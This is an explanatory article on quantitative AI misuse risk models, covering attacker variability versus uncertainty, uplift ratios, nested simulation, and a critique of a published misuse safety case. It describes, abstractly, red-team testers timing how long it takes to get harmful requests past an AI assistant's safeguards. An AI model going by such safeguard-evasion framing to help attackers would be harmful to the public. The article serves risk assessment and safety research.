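# Differences between would-be attackers in AI misuse risk models: variability or uncertainty

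## Two meanings of a spread of attackers

Risk models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people would do with the help of an AI system, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks, committing fraud or making weapons, and compare it with the harm they would do without one. Developers and regulators can compare the result with a limit on acceptable risk when deciding whether a system is fit for release. Data on such attacks are scarce, so modellers often ask experts for the inputs, and experts tend to answer with ranges.

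Suppose a model gives an attacker's success probability, the chance that one attempt by one attacker succeeds, as "1% to 30%". This could mean that attackers differ: a beginner succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a seasoned professional almost once in three, and everybody else falls somewhere between. Or it could mean that attackers have some average success rate, and nobody knows whether it is nearer 1% or 30%. In the first case, some attackers do succeed almost a third of the time, and further research won't change that. In the second, there may be no such attackers, and a good study might narrow the range to 4% to 6%. A modeller who confuses the two meanings can badly misjudge how much harm AI adds.

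Risk analysts call real differences between the members of a population *variability*. They call lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity *uncertainty*.

### The distinction in chemical risk assessment

Much of the careful writing on this distinction comes from the study of toxic chemicals. The US National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) defined uncertainty as a lack of precise knowledge of the truth and covered variability in a separate chapter. Some authors had treated variability as just one component of uncertainty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed with the Council and, according to its *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), has advised its assessors since 1995 to distinguish between the two.

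EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), written for the clean-up of hazardous waste sites, introduces variability and uncertainty with the standard example of a population that drinks from one contaminated source. Everyone's water contains the same concentration of the chemical, but the risk differs from person to person because people drink different amounts, have different body weights, stay in the area for different lengths of time and differ genetically in their resistance. For the general US population, the guidance gives a distribution of tap-water intake in which about half of people drink more than 1 litre a day and a tenth drink more than 2. These differences between people are variability, which more data would describe better but not reduce.

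Assessors can be sure that people drink different amounts of water and still be uncertain how much the amounts vary. Uncertainty also affects quantities that the model treats as the same for everyone. In a similar example about lead, EPA points out that a survey can measure water consumption fairly well, while the model may use a single, poorly known constant for the rate at which swallowed lead passes into the blood.

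The same data can describe either kind of spread. EPA imagines a survey of how long workers spend indoors with a contaminant in the air. The spread of the answers shows how much workers differ, but an assessor can also use the answers to calculate how precisely the survey estimates the workers' *average* time. If individual times have a standard deviation of 2 hours, the standard error of the average for a random sample of n workers is 2/√n hours, which is 0.4 hours with 25 workers and 0.1 hours with 400. The standard deviation stays at about 2 hours however many workers answer.

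The National Research Council used the distance to the moon to show what goes wrong when analysts confuse variability with uncertainty. The distance ranges from 221,460 to 252,710 miles because the moon's orbit is an ellipse. An astronomer with a few scattered readings might attribute the differences between them to measurement error, when the moon had moved. The astronomer might also trust those few readings and get the distance wrong. The Council thought this last mistake was probably the most relevant to health risk assessment. Assessors treat a highly variable quantity as constant, or as merely uncertain, and end up with an estimate that is wrong for part of the population and possibly for the average too.

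Which spread matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, Hoffman and Hammonds (1994) asked analysts to define the target of the calculation first. If the target is one fixed but unknown value, such as the exposure of the average person or of one specific person, a single distribution of results expresses how strongly the analyst believes in each possible value. If the target is itself a distribution, such as the exposures of everyone in the population, the analyst needs many alternative versions of that distribution, since any of them might be the true one.

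### The misuse equation

A simple chemical risk equation multiplies concentration by intake by potency. The usual equation for misuse is just as plain:

**expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success probability × harm per success**

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the organisation SaferAI, build their models from these four factors in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They break the success probability down into the steps of an attack. If every step has to work, they multiply the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so three steps at 50% each give a 12.5% chance of success.

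As an example with invented numbers, if 100 attackers each make 2 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of harm, the equation gives an expected harm of $10 million a year.

Attackers differ in three of the four factors. Skill mostly affects the success probability. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues recommend a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Resources such as money, staff and time affect how many attempts an attacker can make. They also affect which targets are within reach, and therefore the harm per success. Intent determines whether someone belongs to the attacker population at all, and it affects how persistent they are after a failure and how much damage they seek, which differs between an extortionist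 who wants a ransom and a saboteur who wants a blackout. The fourth factor, the number of attackers, describes the whole population, so attackers cannot differ in it, and a range around it for a given year can only express uncertainty.

The National Research Council listed four options for handling variability between individuals, and each has a counterpart in modelling attackers. One is to ignore the variability, which causes little error when the variability is small. For example, an assumed adult weight of 70 kg is within 25% of the truth for most adults. This option is poorly suited to attackers whose success probabilities run from 1% to 30%, a thirtyfold difference. Another is to split the population into groups that are each fairly uniform, as the RAND scale does. A third is to plan for the extreme case. Air-pollution assessors long did this by assuming a person who breathes the air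 at the plant boundary day and night for 70 years. The misuse equivalent is to assume that every attacker is an expert. The Council thought this option worked best when protection against the extreme case is also sufficient for everyone else and does not cost too much.

The remaining option is to use the average. The Council considered this sound when only the average outcome matters, as with a carcinogen whose risk rises in proportion to its concentration. But it warned that an average may not describe anyone. If half of all attackers succeed 1% of the time and half succeed 30% of the time, the average is 15.5%, which is far from either group's rate.

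The misuse equation has a further catch, because it multiplies several quantities that all vary. For N attackers, the expected harm is really a sum, in which attacker *i* makes aᵢ attempts with success probability pᵢ and harm hᵢ:

**H = a₁p₁h₁ + a₂p₂h₂ + … + a_N p_N h_N**

Multiplying N by the average of each factor is a safe substitute only if the factors are unrelated across attackers. With attempts and success probability alone,

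**average of (a × p) = (average a × average p) + covariance of a and p**

If skilled attackers also try more often, the covariance is positive and the product of averages is too low. If skilled attackers make a few careful attempts while beginners make many clumsy ones, the covariance is negative and the product is too high. So a modeller who wants only a single number for total harm still needs some idea of how attackers differ.

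### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues first estimate every factor for this case, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. They then ask how most of the factors would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. AI might make a step of the attack more likely to succeed, draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, or let each attacker try more often.

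Uplift is the increase over the baseline. If AI raises the success probability in the invented example from 5% to 6%, expected harm rises from $10 million to $12 million a year. The uplift is 1.2 as a ratio, or $2 million a year as a difference.

Attackers can rank in opposite orders depending on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. A beginner whose chance of success rises from 1% to 3% with AI has an uplift of 3 as a ratio and 2 percentage points as a difference. For a professional who goes from 30% to 36%, the ratio is only 1.2 but the difference is 6 points. If the two make equally many attempts and do equal harm when they succeed, AI adds three times as much expected harm through the professional as through the beginner. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless readers know whether it is a ratio or a difference and which attackers it refers to.

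### Ordinary and nested simulation

When the inputs are ranges, modellers usually combine them with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the result and stores it, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The stored results form a new distribution.

The software works the same way whether the input distributions describe variability or uncertainty, but the meaning of a single pass differs. For variability, EPA suggests picturing each pass as one person. The first drinks 2 litres a day and weighs 65 kg, the second drinks 1 litre and weighs 72 kg, and all the passes together make up a population. For uncertainty, each pass is one possible state of the world, and the spread of results shows how unsure the modeller ought to be.

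Murray and colleagues use an ordinary uncertainty simulation. They ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values could easily prompt an expert to think of the weakest and strongest attackers, but the method treats the answers as uncertainty about the mean. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably underestimates the risk where harm has a fat tail, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total.

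An analyst can also put the distributions for variability and uncertainty into one simulation. EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) lists this as a possible choice and interprets the output as the risk to a randomly selected individual. The output is valid for that narrow purpose, but EPA's Superfund guidance generally advises assessors against combining the two. A single curve hides how much of its width comes from each, which matters when there are many attackers. Differences between attackers largely cancel out in the total, provided that no handful of them dominates it, but a mistake about the average attacker does not, because it shifts the estimate for every attacker in the same direction.

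Nested simulation, which EPA calls two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, keeps them apart by running one loop inside another. Applied to attackers, it goes like this:

1. In the outer loop, draw one value for each uncertain fact about the attacker population, such as the average success probability and how widely attackers differ around it. Hold these values fixed.
2. In the inner loop, draw a large number of individual attackers from the population that those values describe, and calculate the expected harm from each.
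3. Store the results that matter, for example the total harm and the harm from the attacker at the 95th percentile.
4. Go back to the outer loop, draw a new set of values, and repeat the inner loop.

With 1,000 outer and 5,000 inner passes, the computer draws each varying input 5 million times and produces 1,000 complete distributions. Variability is the spread within each distribution, and uncertainty is how much the distributions differ from one another.

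EPA gives a hypothetical example of people who swallow contaminated soil and dust. People vary in how many days a year they are exposed (200 to 350, most often 250) and for how many years. The uncertain quantities are a high-end figure for the amount swallowed, from 50 to 200 milligrams a day, and the longest time anyone stays exposed, from 26 to 40 years. A simulation with 250 outer and 2,000 inner passes gives the person at the 95th percentile of risk a cancer risk of about 19 in a million, with a 90% interval from 9 to 31 in a million. An ordinary simulation that blended the inputs could not separate that person's place in the population, given by the percentile, from the uncertainty about their risk, given by the interval.

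When only one or two quantities are uncertain, EPA prefers to run a few ordinary simulations of variability instead of a nested one, using different fixed values for the uncertain quantities in each run. In the soil example, three such runs put the same person's risk between about 7 and 35 in a million, close to the nested result. Murray and colleagues mention nested simulation as a possible extension but leave it out to keep their first version simple.

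### Both kinds of spread in one input

A single input can contain both variability and uncertainty, and for attackers it usually will. The National Research Council described an example involving chemicals. Hattis and colleagues (1986) used 61 studies to estimate how much people differ in their susceptibility to cancer-causing substances. They estimated, with 90% confidence, that the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale was between 0.9 and 2.7. The most sensitive people are about 36 times as susceptible as the least sensitive if the low figure is correct, and about 50,000 times as susceptible if the high figure is. The standard deviation measures variability between people, and the range of estimates for it reflects uncertainty.

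An expert who answers "1% to 30%" may be thinking of a beginner at one end and a professional at the other, without much confidence in either number. One range cannot separate the difference between attackers from the expert's doubt about each number, so the modeller needs at least two answers, each with its own interval. For example, the average success probability might be 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%, while the most skilled tenth of attackers might succeed 20% of the time, with a plausible range of 10% to 40%. The gap between 5% and 20% is then an estimate of variability, and the intervals around the two figures show the uncertainty.

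## A worked example with one thousand attackers

In this example, a thousand people each attempt a hard kind of attack once a year. All the numbers are invented. Nine hundred of the people are novices, 90 are intermediates and 10 are experts. Everyone in the same group has the same probability of success, and every success does the same harm, so expected harm is proportional to the expected number of successes.

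| Attacker group | Attackers | Success probability without AI | Success probability with AI | Ratio | Expected successes a year without AI | Expected successes a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Intermediates | 90 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| Experts | 10 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 1.1 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 0.057 | 0.123 |

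The example keeps the population fixed at a thousand, although AI may also draw in new attackers. One might look for them in data such as Anthropic's records of accounts banned for cyber misuse.

### The ratio for the whole population

Without AI, the thousand attackers can expect 0.057 successes a year, or about one every 17 or 18 years. With AI they can expect 0.123, about one every 8 years. The uplift is 2.2 as a ratio and 0.066 successes a year as a difference.

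A modeller who has only the three groups' ratios might average them by headcount:

**0.9 × 5 + 0.09 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 1.1 = 4.7**

AI raises the success probability of an attacker picked at random by an average factor of 4.7. Multiplying the baseline of 0.057 successes a year by this factor overstates the total, giving 0.27 successes a year, more than twice the correct figure. This is because the novices, who make up nine in ten attackers, become five times as likely to succeed but accounted for only 0.009 of the 0.057 baseline successes.

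The correct weights follow from writing out the two totals. If a group has n attackers with baseline success probability p, and AI multiplies that probability by r, then

**uplift as a ratio = (n₁p₁r₁ + n₂p₂r₂ + n₃p₃r₃) / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃)**

This is an average of the three r's, weighted by each group's share of baseline successes. The shares are 15.8% for novices, 31.6% for intermediates and 52.6% for experts, so the ten experts have more weight than the other 990 attackers combined. The weighted average is 0.158 × 5 + 0.316 × 2.5 + 0.526 × 1.1, which is again 2.2.

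Epidemiologists have the same problem when a drug multiplies the risk of a side effect by different factors in different patients. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) proved that weighting by headcount is correct for averaging differences but generally not for averaging ratios, and they credited Miettinen with stating this rule in 1972. In the example, AI raises an attacker's success probability by 0.000066 on average, and multiplying that by the thousand attackers gives the correct figure of 0.066.

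Records of successful attacks from before AI could in principle supply the weights directly, because they show each group's share of the successes. A modeller would not need to count the novices who failed and left no trace. But there would be very few records of an attack that succeeds once in 17 years, so the modeller would have to estimate n and p. It is then simpler to add up the successes with and without AI and divide the total with AI by the total without it, which Huitfeldt and colleagues also recommend as a way to avoid choosing weights.

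The choice could decide whether a developer releases a system. If the rule were that AI must not triple the expected harm, this system would pass at 2.2 and fail at 4.7.

### The chance of at least one success

For a very destructive attack, a regulator may care less about the average number of successes than about whether there will be any. Nobody succeeds in a given year if all thousand attempts fail. When the attempts are independent and each success probability is small, the chance of that is very close to exp(−λ), where λ is the expected number of successes. So

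**chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−λ)**

With λ at 0.057 and 0.123, the chance goes from 5.5% to 11.6%.

Suppose another modeller uses the same numbers to represent uncertainty. The success probability without AI is 0.00001 with 90% confidence, 0.0002 with 9% and 0.003 with 1%. On each pass, the simulation draws one of these values and applies it to all thousand attackers. In effect, this modeller believes that the attackers are all of one type but doesn't know which.

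| If all attackers are | Modeller's confidence | Expected successes, without and with AI | Chance of at least one, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 0.01 and 0.05 | 1.0% and 4.9% |
| Intermediates | 9% | 0.2 and 0.5 | 18.1% and 39.3% |
| Experts | 1% | 3 and 3.3 | 95.0% and 96.3% |
| Weighted average | | 0.057 and 0.123 | 3.5% and 8.9% |

The expected numbers of successes are the same as before, but the chance of at least one success now rises from 3.5% to 8.9% instead of from 5.5% to 11.6%. The median result is lower still, rising from 1.0% to 4.9%, because 90% of the passes contain only novices. The uplift in this chance, as a ratio, is 2.1 with a real mix of attackers, 2.6 with one shared type, and 4.9 at the median.

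Mistaking a real mix of attackers for a shared type therefore makes the risk look smaller and the effect of AI look larger. A regulator that allowed at most a 10% yearly chance of any successful attack would reject the system if the modeller treated the mix as real, but accept it if the modeller assumed a shared type.

The two chances differ because the curve 1 − exp(−λ) is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening out. FAO's *Quantitative risk characterization*, the UN food agency's guidance on microbes in food, illustrates this with outbreaks that occur at random. If one outbreak is expected each year, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If two are expected, it is only about 86%. A thousand experts would be expected to succeed three times a year without AI, but the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 100%, so the second and third expected successes add much less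 to it than the first. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a concave curve at several points is never more than its height at the average point. Here the average height is 3.5% and the height at the average point is 5.5%.

In years with at least one success, the average number of successes is 1.03 with a real mix of attackers, since two in one year are rare. With one shared type it is 1.64, because a good part of the expected total comes from the unlikely case in which everyone is an expert and several attacks succeed. Both cases have the same expected 0.057 successes a year, but a shared type concentrates them in fewer years. The chance of two or more in a year is about 0.16% with a real mix and 0.96% with a shared type, so for a regulator worried about several attacks in one year, the error runs in the opposite direction from the error in the chance of at least one.

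Nuclear engineers know this bunching well. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, considers two identical backup pumps whose failure rate is uncertain. Multiplying the average failure probability by itself gives a chance of about 1.9 in 100 million that both pumps fail. The correct figure is about 5.8 in 100 million, because if the unknown rate is high, it is high for both pumps.

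If all attackers face the same obstacle and nobody knows how hard it is, one shared unknown is the right model, because their success probabilities rise and fall together. The error comes from applying one draw to everyone when the attackers differ. If the simulation draws each attacker's type separately, with the same 90%, 9% and 1% probabilities, the chance of at least one success without AI returns to 5.5%.

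### Uncertainty about the group sizes

So far the sizes of the three groups have been known exactly. In practice a modeller would be unsure of them, and especially of the number of experts. Suppose it could be anything from 0 to 20, with each number equally likely. There are still 90 intermediates, and novices make up the rest of the thousand. The attackers' differences are now variability and the number of experts is uncertainty, so a nested simulation can keep them apart:

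1. In the outer loop, draw the number of experts. If the draw is 6, the population has 6 experts, 90 intermediates and 904 novices. Hold it fixed.
2. In the inner loop, go through the thousand attackers one by one and look up each one's success probability without AI and with AI.
3. Add up the probabilities. With 6 experts the totals are 0.045 and 0.110.
4. Store the results of interest. Here the ratio is 2.4, the difference is 0.065, and the chance of at least one success goes from 4.4% to 10.4%.
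5. Return to the outer loop, draw a new number of experts, and repeat a few thousand times.

Because everyone in a group is alike, the inner loop is simple addition.

The middle 90% of the outer draws run from 1 expert to 19, with these results:

| Result | With 1 expert | With 10 experts | With 19 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without AI | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.152 |
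| Uplift as a ratio | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Uplift as a difference | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Chance of at least one success without AI | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance of at least one success with AI | 8.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| Experts' share of baseline successes | 10% | 53% | 68% |

The baseline almost triples across the range, and the ratio changes considerably, but the difference hardly changes. AI adds 0.0003 to an expert's success probability and 0.00004 to a novice's, so replacing a few novices with experts barely affects the total increase. A modeller unsure how many attackers are experts could therefore be fairly confident about the extra harm from AI while knowing much less about the baseline harm. With other numbers, the extra harm could be the more uncertain of the two.

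Step 2 uses the same population with and without AI, which keeps the ratio between 1.8 and 3.3. If the computer drew the number of experts separately for the two cases, it would sometimes compare a population without experts to one with 20, and the ratio could be anywhere between 1.04 and 5.7.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, separating the two kinds of spread can lead people to misinterpret the bounds on an estimated probability. In this example, the modeller's estimated chance of at least one success next year without AI is 5.5%, the average over all the outer draws. The interval from 3.0% to 8.0% shows how far that estimate might move if somebody counted the experts.

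A recent study of air pollution shows what the extra loop can add with real data. In *Hierarchical Second-Order Monte Carlo Simulation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Živković, Lazović and colleagues (2026) estimated the cancer risk from breathing combustion products at a Serbian primary school. An ordinary simulation gave a risk of 2.2 in a million for the child at the 95th percentile. The nested version, which drew the means and spreads of the input distributions in its outer loop, gave an average of 2.5 in a million for the same percentile, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.7, a sixfold range that the single figure didn't show. But the researchers had few air samples and partly relied on common practice to decide how uncertain each mean and spread was, so the width of the interval reflects their choices as well as the data. The width of the 0 to 20 range for experts in this example also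 depends partly on such choices.

### What more research could narrow

More data could narrow the range for the number of experts, so the range counts as uncertainty by the practical test that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) suggest in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. If a good study found that there were between 8 and 12 experts, the ratio would lie between 2.1 and 2.3, and the chance of at least one success with AI would lie between 11.0% and 12.1%.

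After the study, an expert would still be 300 times as likely as a novice to succeed without AI. Even someone who knew the population perfectly could not predict whether an attack will succeed next year. With 10 experts, the chance of a successful attack would still be 11.6%.

Information can nonetheless explain variability. In their *Microbiological Risk Assessment Guidance for Food* (2021), FAO and the World Health Organization note that knowing which food products were frozen, chilled or left warm explains part of the variation between them. Likewise, knowing which attackers are experts would let a modeller, or the police, deal with them separately. A change in the world can also alter variability, though research cannot. In this example, AI cuts the gap between experts and novices from 300-fold to 66-fold.

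A modeller who believed that all attackers shared one type would expect research to identify that type and move the baseline chance of at least one success to 1.0%, 18% or 95%. Such a modeller might examine 20 attackers, find mostly novices, and settle on 1.0%, becoming more confident in a less accurate estimate. In the real mix, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no experts, even though experts account for more than half of baseline successes.

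### When the distinction is harmless

A modeller can often ignore the difference between variability and uncertainty. It has no effect if the model is linear, its inputs are independent and the modeller wants only the mean. The expected number of successes in the example meets all three conditions, so both readings gave the same values, 0.057 and 0.123.

A model is linear in an input if equal changes in the input always produce equal changes in the result. Running a linear model on the average input gives the same answer as averaging its results over all the inputs. The two answers are also nearly the same if the model's curve is close to a straight line over the range that matters. Deng points out that 1 − exp(−x) is almost equal to x when x is below about 0.01. If the thousand attackers each tried once a century instead of once a year, the yearly chance of at least one success without AI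 would be 0.0570% with a real mix and 0.0565% with one shared type, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The error in the yearly example comes from the cases with 0.2 or 3 expected successes, where the curve is no longer close to a straight line.

The assumption that attempts and skill are independent fails more easily. Suppose the 10 experts made five attempts a year each and everyone else still made one. The average attacker would make 1.04 attempts with a success probability of 0.000057, and multiplying these averages together and by 1,000 attackers gives 0.059 expected successes without AI. The correct figure is 0.177, three times as high, because attempts and skill now have a positive covariance. The uplift ratio would fall to 1.4. Estimates for multi-step attacks can be wrong in the same way if attackers who are good at one step are also good at the next.

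The third condition rules out percentiles, medians and the chance of passing a threshold. Ratios also need care, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Across the outer draws in the nested simulation, the stored ratios average 2.3, but dividing the average number of successes with AI by the average number without it gives 2.2. The gap is small, but it would grow if the baseline were less certain.

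When only a total matters, modellers can leave the variability out of the simulation by asking experts for the total directly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* has experts estimate totals for one region, period and scenario, so every input is a single unknown number and every distribution expresses uncertainty. For the thousand attackers, modellers would ask how many successes a year to expect from all of them together. An expert who pictured only a typical novice would answer 0.01 instead of 0.057.

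If it is unclear whether the conditions hold, FAO and WHO suggest running the model twice, once with the uncertain inputs fixed at their expected values and once with all inputs varying together. Without AI, the yearly chance of at least one success is 5.5% whether the number of experts is fixed at 10 or varies from 0 to 20. A regulator who wanted only that figure could skip the nested simulation, but would need it to find out how much counting the experts might change the figure.

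## The misuse safety case by Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, researchers from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other institutions sketched one for an imaginary AI company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). They suppose that the company's AI assistant would be dangerous if it answered every request. The company therefore has to argue that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen limit, rather than that the assistant is unable to help attackers.

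Murray and colleagues use probability distributions to express their uncertainty about averages. Clymer and colleagues instead use a distribution to describe how attackers differ in the time they are willing to invest, and single numbers or curves for almost everything else.

### From safeguard tests to expected harm

The company starts by testing its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need, and a paid group of testers, called a red team, tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each tester, the company plots the number of fulfilled requests against the time spent getting past the safeguards. It studies some safeguards, such as account bans, separately and increases each tester's time by the delay they would cause.

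A second step, the uplift model, turns these delays into harm. The expected annual harm is

**R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

| Symbol | Meaning | Does it differ between attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | No, one number for the whole population |
| D | Expected damage per success | No |
| t | Time invested in an attempt | Yes |
| f(t) | How common each length of time is among attackers | This curve describes the differences |
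| p(t) | Success probability after investing time t | No, one curve for everybody |

The integral weights the success probability at each length of time attackers might invest by how common that length is, then adds up the results to give the average success probability of an attempt. The rest of the formula is the familiar misuse equation, with the number of attackers and their attempts per year merged into a.

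The company calculates R for an assistant with safeguards and for a world without the assistant. The uplift is the first value minus the second. The two calculations use the same a, D and f(t), and only the success curve differs. Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the baseline success curve.

The printed equation for the world without the assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses p_pre, the success curve for an assistant *without safeguards*, although Clymer and colleagues define a separate baseline curve, p_none, that appears in none of their equations. As printed, the calculation would compare an assistant with safeguards to one without them. Safeguards only add time, so the uplift could never be above zero and every assistant would pass. The rest of the argument makes sense only if p_none replaces p_pre in this equation.

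Another equation describes what safeguards do:

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number an attacker makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 42 requests and makes 2 a day, which takes 21 days. If the safeguards add 14 days, the attacker needs 35 days to reach the same success probability. The function f(t) determines how many attackers give up because of the added time.

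### Attackers who quit and attackers who persist

An invented example shows why the model needs a whole distribution of times. Suppose an attack without AI takes six months of work and then has a 10% chance of success, so anyone who stops earlier fails. Suppose also that 90% of attackers quit after one month and 10% persist for twelve months.

An attacker who spends the average time, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 months, never succeeds. But the tenth of attackers who persist for 12 months each have a 10% chance, so the population's success rate is 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Now suppose that AI cuts the necessary time to two months. The attacker who spends 2.1 months then has a 10% chance, but the population's success rate is still 1%, because the quitters still stop too early and the persistent attackers already had enough time.

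| Time the attack takes | Success rate if everyone is average | Success rate of the real population |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (no AI) | 0% | 1% |
| 2 months | 10% | 1% |
| 21 days | 10% | 10% |

With 50 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the baseline harm is $5 million a year. AI that cut the time to two months would not increase this harm, but a model based on the average attacker would show an increase from zero to $50 million. The integral avoids this error because it applies the success curve to each group before averaging.

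Safeguards can have an equally abrupt effect. If AI cuts the time to 21 days, the population's success rate rises to 10%. Safeguards that add 14 days push the time past one month, and the rate falls back to 1%, but safeguards that add only 7 days leave it at 10%. Real attackers would not all quit on the same day, so the change would be more gradual, but the result would still depend heavily on how many give up around the time required.

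Data on terrorism suggest that attackers do vary this much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses 272 cases from the American Terrorism Study with usable information on timing. Planning took at most 20 days in a quarter of these cases, at most 95 days in half, and more than 285 days in a quarter. In the National Institute of Justice's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008), planning took an average of 92 days for international terrorists and 14 days for environmental ones, though the report cautions that a few very long plots distort such averages. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with lone attackers, and START (2014), a US research centre on terrorism, found that lone actors and members of groups spend about equally long on planning.

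Planning times are still a poor substitute for f(t). Someone who attacked after 20 days might have been willing to carry on for a year, and people who gave up often leave no record. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* that lone actors tend to choose simple attacks, whereas the safety case concerns large-scale harm. Experts would have to estimate f(t) for such an attack with little evidence.

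For doubtful inputs, Clymer and colleagues would choose conservative values, meaning ones that overstate the risk. It is hard to know which values are conservative for f(t). A cautious expert might assume that every attacker persists for twelve months. In the example, the success rate would then be 10% both without AI and with an unprotected assistant that cuts the time to 21 days. The estimated uplift would be zero, although the true uplift is 9 percentage points. This happens because overstating attackers' persistence also overstates the baseline, which the model subtracts.

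### What all novices have in common

The model covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A penniless teenager and an engineer with some savings could both qualify, and they would have the same success curve despite the large differences between them.

The shared curve can account for differences in skill between attackers, at least for the baseline. Since p(t) is the success probability of someone who invests time t, experts can average over the skills of the people who invest that much. If persistent attackers are also the most skilled, the curve can reflect this.

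The model can go wrong when AI shifts the curve. In the example, the 10% chance of success describes only the persistent attackers, because nobody else gets that far. Once AI cuts the time to 21 days, the model applies the same 10% to the quitters. If the quitters are less able and succeed only 2% of the time, the population's success rate with AI is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, so the model's 10% overestimates the risk. It would underestimate the risk if able people tended to quit early because they had better things to do.

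The model also assumes that every successful attack causes the same damage, D. If persistent attackers do more damage than others, the covariance is positive and the model's total is too low. Damage does vary between attacks. Schuurman and colleagues cite an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack, while Anders Breivik killed 77 people in 2011.

The number of attempts is fixed too, so the model cannot account for AI tempting new people to try. In RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, by contrast, falling costs steadily enlarge the set of actors with an incentive to acquire a dangerous capability. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts in the example from 50 to 100 but leaves the success rate at 1%. Harm rises from $5 million to $10 million a year, but the model's estimate of uplift is zero.

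Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but maintain that a company can make all of them conservative. Entering a larger value for *a* does not help here, because the same *a* multiplies both the baseline and the risk with AI. If the two success rates are equal, the difference is still zero. The company would need to use a higher value of *a* with AI than without it.

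Clymer and colleagues also count people as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on the task. They assume that nobody could cause large-scale harm in less time. About one in five of the terrorism cases that Zhang describes involved ten days of planning or less. If AI ever made a complex attack feasible that quickly, a model with this cutoff would leave out people who plan so briefly.

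### The exclusion of experts

The equation does not include experts. Clymer and colleagues exclude them by claiming, near the top of the argument, that the assistant could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The only evidence they list for this claim is an expert assessment of the results of dangerous-capability tests.

Uplift here is the difference that AI makes, and it can be larger for people who already know how to carry out an attack than for beginners. Suppose that, besides the 50 novices, two experts a year make an attempt, that AI raises their success probability from 30% to 36%, and that each success causes $100 million of damage. AI then adds 2 × 0.06 × $100 million = $12 million of expected damage a year through the experts, even if safeguards have cut the novices' uplift to zero. To justify excluding experts, a company would need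 to estimate how many there are, how much the assistant helps them and how much damage they do, which are the same quantities that the model requires for novices.

Such an assessment may be inconclusive. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. A company can therefore test extensively and still be unable to exclude stronger attackers from consideration, though this does not show that the model would have helped them much. In Zhang's survey of twelve companies' safety policies, those of Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI mention experts or highly skilled actors as well as less skilled ones.

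A company could also test the claim on people, as RAND did in its trial with novices and technical participants. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make this kind of measurement standard practice.

The mathematics allows for more than one attacker group. A company could give experts their own a, D, p(t) and f(t), calculate the integral for each group and add the results. It would also need testers skilled enough to stand in for experts. In separate research on fraud, AISI distinguished between non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups.

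### Pooling the testers' results

After the tests, the company has one curve per tester. It combines the curves into a single distribution of the time needed to get a given number of requests past the safeguards, and extrapolates from it.

That distribution combines several kinds of spread. Testers differ in ability, which is variability, and the same tester can be lucky or unlucky. A small team also leaves the company unsure what a larger one would have achieved, which is uncertainty. Once the company has pooled the results, nobody can separate these kinds of spread.

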